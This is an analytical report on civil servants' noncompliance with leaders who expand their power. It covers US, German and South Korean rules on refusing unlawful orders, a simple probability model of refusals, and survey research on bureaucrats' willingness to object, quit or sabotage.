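# Civil service noncompliance as a check on leaders who expand their power

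## Why executives need officials and how officials can refuse

Civil service noncompliance is any failure by government officials to carry out an order as intended. It ranges from open refusal to quiet delay and happens in every government, usually without outsiders hearing about it. It becomes a constitutional question when the order comes from an elected leader who wants to escape the legal limits on the office. Such a leader needs officials to audit an opponent's taxes, withdraw a broadcaster's licence or count the votes in a disputed district, and those officials may object, stall, tell a journalist or quit.

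People have long disputed whether citizens should welcome this resistance. *Bureaucratic Resistance and the National Security State* (Ingber 2018) describes the two extremes of the American debate. One holds that the bureaucracy is a shadowy "deep state" that answers to neither the public nor the president, and the other that resisting officials are a necessary restraint on a presidency that would otherwise be imperial. Both accounts can be true of the same agency in the same year, because so much depends on what the officials were ordered to do.

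### How elected leaders weaken the limits on their power

Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of democratic institutions by people who hold office legally. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, used the term more broadly to include military coups, and showed that open-ended coups had declined since the Cold War. So had the "executive coup", in which an elected leader suspends the constitution all at once. Bermeo counted five in the 1990s and only one in a democracy, Niger, between 2000 and 2013. Elected leaders now more often remove or weaken the institutions that limit their power one by one, which Bermeo named executive aggrandizement. Each change goes through a vote or a legal decree, so the leader can present it as the will of the people.

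Bermeo's examples include Turkey, where in 2014 Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government passed a law that let the justice minister directly appoint members of the High Council of Judges and control the board that disciplines judges. Within six months, more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts. To remove them, a minister needs other people to draw up the lists, write the notices and stop the salaries. In Ecuador, 82 percent of voters backed Rafael Correa's proposal for a constitutional assembly and 64 percent approved the constitution it wrote, yet Correa cautioned that he and his supporters "had won the elections, but not power".

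A 2024 volume from the American Academy of Political and Social Science distinguishes three routes to executive aggrandizement: legislative capture, popular votes that override institutions, and outright power grabs by the executive. Power grabs probably depend most on officials, because the leader has no new statute or referendum to point to and the change takes effect only to the extent that ministries act on it.

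### Career officials and political appointees

A leader works through two kinds of officials. A career official, or civil servant, is a government employee who is hired on merit and stays when governments change. A political appointee is chosen by the leader or government of the day and normally leaves with it. In *Bureaucratic Resistance from Below*, a post written just after Donald Trump's election in 2016, the law professor Jennifer Nou explained that American career staff have staying power because the law protects their tenure and salary, appointees cannot dismiss them without a difficult fight, and many bring professional norms from training in law or a technical field.

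The United States relies on political appointees far more than other democracies do. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Politicization of Federal Leadership*, a president can make more than 4,000 appointments, while most countries have a few dozen to a few hundred. Even so, appointees are a small share of the federal workforce. American University (2026) reported that more than two million federal employees received a resignation offer in 2025, and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration's Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency* estimated that cuts had removed nearly 10 percent of federal personnel by that November. That still leaves more than 400 employees for each appointment.

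The balance is nonetheless shifting toward political appointees. In January 2026 the government had 1,835 "Schedule C" appointees, confidential and policy aides who don't need Senate confirmation, which the Partnership calls the highest number in at least 40 years. Over the preceding year, the number of career members of the Senior Executive Service, the government's top managers, fell from 8,127 to 5,837. In October, Newhouse (2026), in *Trump quietly hired political appointees under a new job classification*, reported that the administration had also begun to fill another category, Schedule G, which those counts leave out.

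A leader needs both political appointees and career officials because they do different work. Appointees turn campaign promises into instructions, and without them an agency goes on doing what it did before. Career officials know which statute, database or contractor is needed to carry out those instructions, and often they know what the agency is already doing. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, complains that career lawyers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not tell appointees about major cases, so the appointees had to read public court filings to learn their own agency's position. The institute presents this as proof of obstruction, but it is at least as good evidence that appointees can do little when career staff withhold information.

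### The gap between an order and its result

In 1952, when General Dwight Eisenhower was running to succeed him, President Harry Truman liked to predict that Eisenhower would find the presidency nothing like the army. He would say "Do this! Do that!", Truman said, "and nothing will happen". Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who had worked for Truman, recounts the remark in *Presidential Power* (1960). In 1958, an Eisenhower aide told Neustadt that the president still expected a decision to settle the matter, and reacted with "shocked surprise" when it came back "undone or done wrong". Neustadt concluded that presidential power is the power to persuade. Congress supplies agencies' money and legal authority, so the officials who receive a president's order also have other people to answer to.

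Truman's remark was a poor forecast of Eisenhower's presidency. Jonathan Bernstein says so in a Bloomberg View column defending Neustadt's theory, *The 1960 Book That Explains Why Trump Is a Failure* (2017), and Greenstein's *Standing Neustadt on His Head* (2010) supplies the evidence. Notes and letters kept by Eisenhower's secretary, which scholars could not read until the 1970s, show that he preferred to work through intermediaries. In one call he asked his Treasury secretary to have a Texas oil magnate bring Lyndon Johnson, then the Senate Democratic leader, into line. He also made his advisers argue in front of him before he decided, which Greenstein credits with uniting them behind the administration's programme. Eisenhower therefore got results by securing cooperation, as Neustadt thought a president had to.

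The gap between leaders' orders and what officials do looks much the same from lower down. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) drew on time as a junior Justice Department lawyer to describe a bureaucracy in which information is siloed and decisions are made in many places. Civil servants there have enormous autonomy, mostly because nobody can closely supervise millions of people rather than because they have formal authority. Most of the gap comes from ordinary friction, but some of it is deliberate.

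### Forms of noncompliance, from the quietest to the most open

Quiet delay is the hardest form of noncompliance to see. The America First Policy Institute accuses regulatory staff at the Department of Labor of using it. According to the institute, about a dozen of them said they needed a year to draft a priority regulation, which it thinks one competent private lawyer could have done in two to three weeks. The accusation comes only from the appointees' side. Delay is also hard to prove, since a late draft looks the same whether the cause is protest, short staffing or a hard subject.

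Shirking means deliberately putting less effort into a task one objects to. When President Ronald Reagan set out to cut the food stamp budget, some career staff at the Agriculture Department's Food and Nutrition Service did only the minimum. Nou quotes one employee who did what was "technically required" and would explain the policies but "not be an advocate" for them.

Sabotage goes further, because the official makes a policy fail while appearing to carry it out. *Uncivil Obedience*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, describes a similar tactic, in which dissenters disrupt a legal scheme by following its rules too literally. For example, a clerk who dislikes a new permit might send back every application that lacks a middle initial. *Bureaucratic Resistance and Policy Inefficiency*, by Heo and Wirsching, presents a theoretical model of sabotage. In the model, officials who oppose a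 reform let public services get worse after it, and voters, who judge the reform by the service they receive, blame the politician. The model does not measure how often officials behave this way.

Officials who object internally make their views known, at least inside the organisation. Scholars call this "voice", a term that also covers objecting to an overseer. Nou gives the example of a record that EPA career staff helped to build under President George W. Bush, which set out legal routes to regulating greenhouse gases in more than 600 pages. The agency's appointed head added a sceptical preface but still published it. An appointee with a reputation to protect finds it awkward to decide against such a record, and this one later helped to make regulation possible.

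Officials can take a matter outside the chain of command by leaking or reporting it. Mark Felt, a senior official at the Federal Bureau of Investigation, told the Washington Post about the Nixon administration's illegal acts during the Watergate scandal. Other officials go to an inspector general, a watchdog inside the agency with legal authority to investigate fraud and abuse. Officials' cooperation with an inspector general helped produce a report on politicised hiring in George W. Bush's Justice Department.

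Officials can openly refuse to do what they are told. The America First Policy Institute reports that some career lawyers refused to draft documents whose positions they disagreed with. Nou calls such refusals "civil servant disobedience" when they are public, sincere and made in an official capacity, by analogy with the civil disobedience of private citizens.

Officials can also resign, which ends their part in the matter. Scholars group resignation with retirement and transfer as "exit." A quiet resignation may suit the leader, since it frees a post for a supporter, but a public one does the leader more harm. Government Executive's *Political Appointees* page carries a report that 200 Justice Department employees who left under Trump later jointly accused the administration of a coordinated effort to undermine career staff.

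More open resistance is not always more effective. A leak can stop a plan that a resignation would not, and an unnoticed delay can outlast the government. Openness mainly affects the risk to the official. Nou notes that some officials who resisted faced sanctions, demotion or transfer, and others lost their superiors' confidence and with it any say in policy.

### Lawful, doubtful and plainly unlawful orders

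How to judge these acts depends on the order behind them. An elected government may shrink the food stamp programme if the law allows, and an employee who drags out the work because he dislikes the order is putting a private preference ahead of the voters' choice. Critics who speak of a "deep state" have a good case here. The same criticism applies to Heo and Wirsching's officials, who degrade a public service to escape a reform that a politician had the right to enact.

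Competent lawyers disagree about orders of doubtful legality. Under President Barack Obama, agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the US agency that carries out deportations, objected to directives on undocumented immigrants that they believed required them to break federal law. The administration held that the directives were lawful. The agents sued, which put the question to a court with authority to answer it. Their case is also a reminder that officials resist presidents of both parties.

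A plainly unlawful order, such as an instruction to falsify an election return, leaves no such room for argument. The case for refusing is clearest here, but Nou still sets conditions on open defiance, which Michael Herz lists in his review of Nou's article *Civil Servant Disobedience* for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. Superiors must have stopped listening to career staff. The official must have tried every internal remedy that is not futile, must keep to matters within their own expertise and professional norms, and must accept the legal consequences. The order must also clearly violate a value such as legality, scientific integrity or morality, so a lawful but morally repugnant order might sometimes qualify. Herz objects that clarity alone is the wrong test, since an order can be clearly illegal in a trivial way, and suggests asking whether the disobedience is proportionate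 to its cause.

Leaders who pursue executive aggrandizement have good reason to avoid plainly unlawful orders. On Bermeo's account, they change the rules by vote or decree, so the instructions officials receive tend to look lawful, or at worst doubtful. The damage may show only when someone considers an instruction alongside earlier ones. An official who waits for an unmistakable crime may therefore wait until the process is complete, while one who acts earlier risks defying a legitimate government. The law on what officials may do in this position varies by country and rank.

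### How many refusals it takes

A small calculation helps show why replacement matters so much. Its numbers were invented for this report and are not evidence about any real government.

Suppose an order needs n steps, each in the hands of one official. Each official refuses with probability p, independently of the others. If someone refuses, the leader can try up to r replacements at that step, and each of them also refuses with probability p. A step fails only if the original official and all r replacements refuse, which happens with probability p^(r+1). The order goes through only if every step succeeds, so its chance of success is

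(1 − p^(r+1))^n

Suppose an order must pass through ten steps, and the official at each step has a one-in-ten chance of refusing. If the leader cannot replace anyone, the chance that the order is carried out is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so it fails nearly two times in three. Even if replacements are just as likely to refuse, allowing one at each step raises the chance of success to 0.99^10, or about 0.90, and allowing a second raises it to about 0.99.

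Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky had earlier multiplied probabilities in a similar way to argue that it is surprising any federal programme succeeds. Alexander (1989) replied in *Improbable Implementation* that their result depended on their assumptions, that the probabilities had no empirical basis, and that the model fitted only one special case of how governments put policy into effect.

The assumption that officials decide independently matters most here, because officials watch one another. One refusal may embolden the next official, or one swift dismissal may frighten the rest. In the extreme case, all the officials and all their possible replacements make the same choice, obeying nine times in ten and refusing one time in ten. The order then succeeds with probability 0.9 however many replacements the leader has. This collective refusal is less likely than at least one refusal among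 ten irreplaceable officials who decide independently, which has a probability of 0.65. But in this example, it is the only kind of refusal that the leader cannot overcome by bringing in more replacements.

The formula also treats every step as equally important. In practice, a leader can skip some steps, while others need the signature of a particular officer who has no lawful substitute. If one of the ten steps requires such an officer and the other nine each allow one replacement, the chance of success falls from 0.90 to 0.82.

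## When an official may refuse an order

The law affects how often officials refuse orders, because it determines who bears the consequences when an official misjudges one. Most officials in doubt will obey if a mistake can end their career, but some will refuse orders they merely dislike if there is no penalty for being wrong. The United States, Germany and South Korea divide this risk differently, and South Korea has been trying to change its rules since its president tried to impose martial law in December 2024.

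### The United States: protection from punishment

US federal law forbids managers to dismiss, demote or reassign an employee, or threaten to do so, for refusing an order that "would require the individual to violate a law, rule, or regulation". This is one of the "prohibited personnel practices" listed in section 2302 of Title 5 of the US Code, under clause (b)(9)(D).

Congress added the words "rule, or regulation" to the clause in the Follow the Rules Act of 2017, after a State Department official lost a case. Timothy Rainey oversaw a contract and refused to tell the contractor to rehire a subcontractor, because he believed this would break federal procurement regulations. His superiors took away his oversight duties. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that "law" in the clause meant only statutes, so it did not protect Rainey.

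An employee punished for refusing can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, an agency that investigates such cases. If the office finds that the complaint has merit, it can ask the employer to undo the punishment and, if that fails, take the case to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a three-member tribunal for federal employees. If the office drops the complaint or has not acted after 120 days, the employee can go to the board without the office. The employee must show that the refusal contributed to the punishment. The employer then loses unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the refusal.

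That burden of proof favours the employee, but only once the employee has shown that the order was unlawful. A neighbouring provision protects employees who report what they "reasonably" believe to be a violation, even if they are mistaken. The refusal clause has no such wording about belief. Read literally, it protects only employees who are right about the law, and an employer may discipline or dismiss one who refused a lawful order in good faith. An employee who is unsure therefore has a strong reason to report the order and carry it out in the meantime.

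The clause also excludes the Federal Bureau of Investigation, the main intelligence agencies, and posts that the government has exempted from competitive hiring because of their "policy-determining" or similar character. The last exclusion is one reason the reclassification of career staff matters so much. Managers can also hurt an employee in ways the clause does not cover, such as revoking a security clearance. Revocation can end a career, and since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling the board has had no power to review the merits of that decision.

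Enforcement depends on the board being able to decide appeals. It had too few members to do so from January 2017 to March 2022, so some employees waited years for a final answer. Even when the board can act, it only remedies the harm to the employee. The order stands, and a manager can immediately give it to a colleague.

### Germany: object, then obey

Section 63 of Germany's Federal Civil Service Act makes federal civil servants fully and personally responsible for the legality of what they do on duty. An official who doubts that an order is lawful must tell the immediate superior without delay, a step Germans call remonstration. If the superior insists and the doubts remain, the official must raise them with the next higher superior.

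If that second superior confirms the order, the official must carry it out, and responsibility passes to the superiors who insisted on it. The official can demand the confirmation in writing. If imminent danger leaves no time to reach the second superior, the official must obey the first superior and is likewise released from responsibility.

An official must not carry out an order, even a confirmed one, if the act would violate human dignity, or if it would be a criminal or regulatory offence and the official can recognise it as one. An official who obeys such an order is not released from responsibility.

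In Germany, expressing doubt about an order is therefore less risky than staying silent. An official who objects and turns out to be wrong has only done what the act requires. One who has doubts but silently carries out an unlawful order may be disciplined and, in cases of intent or gross negligence, may have to compensate the state for its losses. But refusing an order after it has been confirmed is a breach of duty, even if a court later finds the order unlawful, unless one of the exceptions applies.

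The German rule works well against carelessness, since two superiors have to review the problem and one may have to confirm the order in writing. It works less well against a government that breaks the law deliberately. Such a government seldom needs to order an obvious crime, so its ministries can confirm the order and have it carried out, though they may leave a written record of who insisted. In the previous section's calculation, the rule would bring the chance of a lasting refusal close to zero for any order that is unlawful but not obviously criminal.

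### South Korea: rewriting the duty of obedience

Article 57 of South Korea's National Public Officials Act requires officials to obey their superiors' official orders. When the act passed in 1949, it also gave them a right to state their opinions. The military removed that right in a 1963 revision, according to Asia Business Daily's *From Obedience to Conviction*. In a 1988 judgment on police officers who had tortured a student to death, the Supreme Court held that a plainly illegal command is not an official order and that nobody has a duty to follow it. Officials still had to guess which commands a judge would later find plainly illegal.

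On November 25, 2025, almost a year after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, the government announced that it would replace the article. Officials would work under the "guidance and supervision" of their superiors (Hwang 2025, *South Korea pushes for soldiers, civil servants to have right to refuse*). The change would let them object to an instruction, and refuse it if they had reasonable grounds to believe it was unlawful. It would bar agencies from disciplining them or denying them promotion for doing either.

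The words "reasonable grounds" would protect an official who was wrong about an order's legality, as long as the mistake was reasonable. That is more protection than the American clause offers on its face. The government left the procedure for judging legality to a later decree, so the proposal did not settle who decides what is reasonable, or how quickly.

It is uncertain whether the new Article 57 has become law. The government planned to send the bill to the National Assembly by the end of 2025, to take effect about six months after passage. The same package included leave for infertility treatment, according to a photo caption in Asia Business Daily's *76-Year-Old 'Duty of Obedience for Public Officials' Abolished*. A Korean newspaper report, *공무원 난임휴직 최대 2년까지 쓴다* (이, 2026), states that officials could take that leave from December 3, 2026, so at least part of the package seems to have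 passed. Because a legislature can split a package, that part may have passed without the obedience clause, and the new wording is best treated as a proposal until there is firmer evidence.

The similar change for soldiers has moved more slowly. A bill from ten lawmakers of the ruling bloc would let soldiers refuse orders that are "clearly unlawful", a stricter test than the one for civilians. Opposition lawmakers feared that soldiers would abuse the right and disrupt the chain of command. In June 2026 the defence ministry was still reviewing the text, as Hwang (2026) reported in *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?*. The ministry was considering a step toward the German model, in which soldiers would object first so that someone could assess the order's legality before any refusal.

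A government can protect open refusal and still punish quiet resistance. In July 2026 the personnel ministry proposed at least a pay cut for officials who delay or neglect their work without a valid reason, Asia Business Daily reported in *Minimum Pay Reduction for Passive Civil Servants*. The rule would apply from October 1. Together, the two proposals would reward officials for stating their objection and punish those who only stall. But a superior could treat an official's honest legal doubts as neglect.

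A legal right to refuse an order may matter less than the habits of the people who receive it. The soldiers sent to the National Assembly on the night of martial law had no statutory right to refuse, yet I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* credits their professional ethics with preventing a much worse outcome.

### The objection that nobody elected the officials

The same complaint arises in all three systems. Voters chose the leader, not the officials, and can remove the leader at the next election. When an official blocks a policy, voters lose something they were entitled to and usually cannot tell whom to blame.

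The political scientist Herman Finer made the classic version of this case in 1941. He was replying to Carl Friedrich, who had argued that modern officials must answer largely to professional standards because their work is too technical for politicians to supervise in detail. Finer argued that an official's sense of duty cannot replace control by elected representatives. He thought officials should give the public what it has asked for through its representatives, even when the officials think it unwise, and that those who answer only to their own consciences will sooner or later abuse their power.

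One reply is that the legislature is elected too, so an official who refuses to break a statute is holding one elected branch to a decision made by another. This reply covers only unlawful orders. The American clause and the Korean proposal have the same limit, so neither protects an official who refuses a lawful policy because it is foolish or cruel. Similarly, US whistleblower law in general does not protect complaints about lawful policy choices.

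A second reply is that some orders damage elections themselves. *Autocracy via Technocracy* (Mangahas, 2026), a note in the Philippine Law Journal, reviews the theory that presidential control makes agencies democratic because voters can punish the president for what the agencies do. This works only if voters can find out what happened and have a fair chance to vote on it. An order to silence broadcasters damages both conditions, whereas an order to cut the food stamp budget leaves them intact. Officials who help silence broadcasters therefore weaken the accountability that was supposed to justify their obedience.

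Other scholars Mangahas discusses base agencies' legitimacy on how they work. Susan Rose-Ackerman wants agencies to consult the public when they make rules. Jerry Mashaw stresses that agencies must give reasons and evidence for what they do, though he accepts that this does not fully make up for their being unelected. These arguments support officials who put their objections on record, but they do little to justify stalling in silence, which involves neither consulting anyone nor giving reasons.

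The objection is still strong on the question of who decides that an order is unlawful. An official's view is only a legal opinion, and officials of every political leaning can persuade themselves that a policy they hate is illegal. The German act leaves the decision to superiors, and American law leaves it to a tribunal afterward. The Korean proposal would let officials act on their own opinion first, so it is the most open to this criticism, and the opposition's fear of abuse is reasonable.

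### Bauer's justification and a doubtful order

The German answer is hard to accept when the superiors themselves are the problem. Bauer (2023) addresses this problem in *Administrative responses to democratic backsliding*. Officials are trained to carry out the choices of their elected superiors neutrally, and this training gives them no guidance when obedience may make them accomplices in the decline of democracy. Bauer describes the dubious demands that governments make when they undermine democracy and the ways officials can react, looks to public administration theory for a justification of resistance, and ends with practical advice on making administrations more resilient.

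Bauer looks for the justification within the profession, which matters because Finer's criticism would defeat a justification based on officials' own politics. The argument has to be that the purpose of neutrality is to let competing parties take turns in power and use the same administration. An official who helps one party end that competition is no longer neutral in any useful sense. On this reading, the official should judge an order by its effect on the democratic system, not by whether the policy is good or bad.

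Mangahas recounts that on February 24, 2006, President Gloria Macapagal-Arroyo of the Philippines declared a state of emergency, citing a coup plot. A week later the National Telecommunications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, issued a circular that banned the broadcast of material that would "tend to propose/incite treason, rebellion, sedition" or endanger the state, and threatened stations with sanctions. A superior at the commission might have asked a career lawyer to draft the circular.

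The order is doubtful because there are arguments both for and against its legality. The commission regulated broadcasters, and that May the Supreme Court upheld part of the emergency proclamation while striking down other parts. But a ban on anything that might "tend to" encourage sedition is broad enough to cover ordinary criticism of the president. Journalists' groups challenged the circular as an unlawful prior restraint, meaning censorship before publication.

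Under the German rule, the lawyer would object twice. If the second superior confirmed the order, the lawyer would then write the draft, because drafting a circular is not a recognisable crime. The American clause would protect a refusal only if the lawyer could show that the order was unlawful. The Korean proposal would probably protect the refusal, because an expert in media law would have reasonable grounds to think the ban was unconstitutional.

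Bauer's approach tends to support resistance, because the circular restricted the criticism that voters need in order to judge a president. But the case for resistance is weaker than it looks in hindsight. The lawyer might have seen only a clumsy response to a real plot, and in 2006 could not have read the 2007 report in which the monitoring group Freedom House cited the circular in its assessment of the Philippines. Given this much doubt, the lawyer would be justified in objecting in writing and refusing to draft the vague wording, but not in sabotage, which would hide the lawyer's reasoning from anyone able to correct it.

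Advice to obey an order now and challenge it later assumes that someone will eventually hear the challenge. Under that advice, the lawyer should have drafted the circular and let the courts decide whether it violated press freedom. But nine years after the circular appeared, neither the Court of Appeals nor the Supreme Court had ruled on that question. The Court of Appeals rejected the journalists' petition because they had used the wrong procedure, and in 2015 the Supreme Court agreed.

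### Whether officials resist at all

In fact, the commission did what the president wanted, which Mangahas considers typical. Mangahas calls bureaucratic resistance a "myth" and argues that Philippine agencies have more often helped to weaken democracy, citing the 2006 circular and a 2018 rule affecting civil society groups under President Rodrigo Duterte. Such rules are useful to a leader seeking more power because Philippine law gives agencies wide discretion to make them and gives the public few ways to contest them.

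If Mangahas is right, the debate over when officials may refuse an order matters less, because few of them will refuse. Contrary to the "deep state" complaint, Mangahas worries that agencies comply too readily, and suggests that attacks on the "deep state" help a president bring agencies under control.

However, two published rules cannot show that resistance is rare. When officials talk a minister out of a bad rule or never finish it, no rule is issued, so a search of issued rules will mostly find compliance. Mangahas counts inaction as a form of resistance, but inaction leaves far less evidence. The cases do show that expert agencies can serve a leader's ends without visible struggle.

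In the note, Mangahas sorts agencies by their legal authority to resist and their incentive to do so, and does not claim that officials never resist. Authority depends on where an agency's power to make rules comes from, how much discretion it has and how closely the law ties it to the president. Incentive depends on how easily the president can remove its leaders, how long their terms are, what limits apply to their appointment and who controls the budget. A right to refuse can protect an official from punishment for one decision, but it does not give the agency its own money or its leaders a fixed term.

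## Why some officials resist and others withdraw or comply

The calculation in the first section gave every official the same chance of refusing an order, but real officials differ widely, and two who work under the same law can respond to the same instruction in opposite ways. Researchers have surveyed civil servants in several countries, most often Brazil, to find out why. Most Brazilian officials asked about a hypothetical harmful order said they would object to it, and a sizeable minority said they would secretly obstruct it. In Israel, where the government actually set out to weaken the courts in 2023, officials who saw a threat to democracy were more inclined to leave and less inclined to speak up.

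### What an official has to weigh

The lawyer whose superior wants a vague ban on seditious broadcasts has to decide whether the ban is wrong. A lawyer who refuses to draft it could lose a promotion, a management post or a career. Refusing could also achieve nothing if a colleague would write the same text that afternoon. So the lawyer's decision depends partly on a guess about what the colleague would do, and the colleague may be making the same guess about the lawyer.

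When a whole unit refuses an order, it is harder to punish than one official who refuses alone, and far more likely to stop the order. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978, in a model of riots and other crowd behaviour, that a small change in one person's willingness to join can greatly change how many people take part. Suppose a unit has ten lawyers. One will refuse whatever happens, another will refuse once one colleague has, another once two have, and so on up to the last, who needs nine. All ten end up refusing. Then suppose the lawyer who needed one companion is replaced by someone who needs two. The first refusal no longer triggers a second, and nine lawyers obey, although the unit's average willingness to refuse has barely changed.

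Scholars borrow the terms "exit" (leaving) and "voice" (objecting) from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), and "shirking" and "sabotage" from *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (1997), by the political scientists John Brehm and Scott Gates. Officials who leave lose their salary. Those who object risk reprisal, and objecting works only if someone listens. Shirking and sabotage are fairly safe as long as nobody is watching closely.

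### How many officials say they would resist

Schuster, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2021), in *Exit, Voice, and Sabotage*, surveyed Brazilian federal officials between July and September 2017, under President Michel Temer. Temer had taken office after Congress impeached the elected president, Dilma Rousseff. A month before the survey, a recording seemed to catch him engaging in bribery, and by the end of the survey some polls put his approval at 3 percent. The researchers chose this government because they wanted to study resistance to a leader who was plainly not serving the public. They asked officials how often they would react in various ways if managers insisted on a policy that the officials were "convinced" was against the public interest and could cause significant harm.

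About 64 percent of respondents said they would at least often try to talk management out of the policy, and 34 percent said they would quit. The survey also covered four kinds of sabotage, all done in private. About 38 percent would often urge colleagues not to implement the policy, 30 percent would inform outside groups or the media, 25 percent would disobey it themselves, and 24 percent would undermine it inside the agency. Only 12 percent would often do all four, while 7.5 percent would rarely or never object, quit or sabotage.

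These shares may not be reliable. The researchers invited 26,616 officials, of whom 3,999 responded and 1,695 finished the questions on both sabotage and motivation. Respondents were better educated than federal staff as a whole, and people with strong feelings about the government may have been more likely to respond. The scale also fits quitting badly because it measures frequency, and people don't quit the same job "often". Some respondents may have hidden their willingness to sabotage because the researchers ran the survey with a government ministry.

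A list experiment is a way around that reluctance. The researcher randomly splits respondents into two groups and shows both the same list of items, with a sensitive item added for one group. Respondents report only how many items they would pick, so no one has to say whether they picked the sensitive one. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share who picked it.

Guedes-Neto and Peters (2021), in *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage in Times of Democratic Backsliding*, used this method with Brazilian municipal officials while Jair Bolsonaro, a right-wing populist, was taking over from Temer. The wording appears in a guide to such methods, Guedes-Neto (2026), *Experimentos de survey na administração pública brasileira*. Respondents read that some situations make civil servants put in less effort, so that they pass tasks to colleagues, do them partially, miss deadlines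 or don't do them at all. Two groups then saw four projects to which a manager might assign an official, such as one that required new training and one that favoured the official's own political group. One group also saw a fifth project, which would reduce citizens' political freedoms, such as freedom of speech or of the press. The average number of projects that respondents thought would make a typical official put in less effort was 1.96 without the fifth project and 2.77 with it. The difference, 0.81, suggests that about 81 percent of respondents thought the fifth project would have this effect.

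That striking figure comes from only 146 people. Based on the standard error that Guedes-Neto reports, the true share could lie anywhere from about 46 percent to 100 percent. The respondents were also judging a typical official, and may have expected better or worse of themselves. An official who puts less effort into a censorship project may delay it by only a few weeks.

Lobo, Marinho and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a larger scale in *Bureaucrats' willingness to resist democratic backsliding*, running two list experiments with 557 federal treasury attorneys during the administration of a far-right president. Many were willing to shirk when a policy was antidemocratic, and fewer were willing to sabotage it. Sabotage is also riskier, since a late legal opinion is easier to explain away than a wrecked case. All the respondents were lawyers, however, who may be more alert than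 other officials to attacks on legal limits.

*Bureaucratic Resistance in Times of Democratic Backsliding* (Guedes-Neto and Peters, 2025) reports survey experiments with 942 officials in Brazil, the United Kingdom and the United States. Officials in all three countries showed a significant readiness to resist illiberal policies, which was highest in Brazil and lowest in the United States.

The ranking may reflect when the officials were surveyed as much as which country they work in. The Americans answered after Joe Biden's election, while Donald Trump was alleging fraud, and the British answered while Boris Johnson was taking the country out of the European Union. The samples are also small for a three-way comparison. If the 942 officials were spread evenly across the countries, and their answers varied as much as those of the 146 Brazilians, chance could produce gaps of up to about 30 percentage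 points.

### Motivation, supervision and fear of dismissal

Schuster and colleagues mainly wanted to explain why officials differ. They measured public service motivation, roughly the desire to serve the public for its own sake, by asking officials how much they agreed with 16 statements such as "I am willing to risk personal loss to help society". Officials who scored one point higher on motivation scored about 0.7 points higher on willingness to object, on a scale from 0 to 4. The difference was 0.5 points for willingness to quit and 0.2 for willingness to sabotage.

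Officials who were attracted to public service because they found it meaningful seemed the most willing to sabotage a harmful policy, while those most prepared to make sacrifices seemed the readiest to quit. This evidence is only suggestive, because the motives overlap heavily and are hard to separate statistically.

Managers were less willing than other staff to sabotage and more willing to object or quit. They can usually reach decision-makers, so they have less need to act in secret. Quitting may also be a smaller sacrifice than it seems, since a tenured Brazilian official can give up a management post and stay in the civil service.

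In a survey of Brazilian career officials, those who thought they would be easy to dismiss were less willing to engage in sabotage, as were those whose superiors supervised them closely. Neither factor was significantly linked to objecting or quitting. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a government that weakens job protection would mainly suppress covert resistance. But Brazilian career officials have permanent contracts and strong protection from dismissal, so the survey included few people who risked losing their careers by objecting. The effect on open objection could be much larger where protection is weak.

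By contrast, Hollibaugh, Miles and Newswander (2020) found in a survey experiment that the likelihood and type of retribution did not significantly affect whether US federal employees said they would rebel. Schuster and colleagues suggest that Brazilian officials have more to fear because the private sector offers them fewer alternatives. Respondents may also discount a punishment they only read about, since they risk nothing by answering.

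The treasury attorneys' answers fit the Brazilian pattern. Resistance, and sabotage in particular, was strongest among attorneys who held no political appointment and saw their role as autonomous. Autonomy could encourage resistance by giving officials room to act unobserved and by leading them to think they work for the law or the public rather than the minister.

Many officials do hold such a view. Hillo and von Schoultz, in *Are Civil Servants Guardians of Liberal Democracy?*, compared 1,385 Finnish ministry officials with 1,719 politicians and 2,182 citizens. The officials supported civil liberties and limits on the executive more strongly than citizens did, and in several cases more strongly than politicians did. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for ideology and demographics. On core electoral norms, however, officials were no more supportive than citizens. The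 results are preliminary, and they measure attitudes, not whether officials would take risks to defend these principles.

### Colleagues, associations and managers

The best evidence on how officials influence one another comes from a preregistered conjoint experiment in *The Organizational Dynamics of Bureaucratic Resistance to Undemocratic Pressures* (Costa Silveira, Lotta and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 2,481 Brazilian federal officials each made six evaluations of invented situations, for a total of 14,886. The details of the situations varied at random, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each detail separately. Preregistration means that they recorded their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

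The situations involved undemocratic demands from political superiors and varied in the official's relations with colleagues, links to professional associations, the agency's expertise and the strength of protection for whistleblowers. Officials were more willing to resist openly when they had support from colleagues or professional associations, or a credible channel for objections. They were less willing to resist silently when colleagues disagreed with them. That makes sense if hidden resistance depends on other people ignoring it, as when an official shelves a file and the person who notices it is missing does not ask for it.

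The survey's main weakness is that the officials who answered may not be typical. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the researchers sent 296,048 invitations, and fewer than one official in a hundred completed the survey. Because the situations were varied at random, they can still be compared fairly, at least among those who took part. But people with an unusual interest in resisting undemocratic orders may have been the most likely to finish the survey, and their reactions may differ from those of other officials. The researchers also ran the survey in 2023, after Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had replaced Bolsonaro, when officials could speak more freely but no longer faced the pressure they were judging.

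In an earlier experiment, conducted while Bolsonaro was still in power, Silveira and Lotta's *Bureaucratic activism in times of democratic backsliding* presented hypothetical situations to 609 officials in environmental and indigenous-affairs agencies, where his government's demands were especially contentious. Union support made these officials more willing to use formal means, such as putting technical advice on record against the government's wishes, while support from colleagues made them more willing to use informal means, including sabotage.

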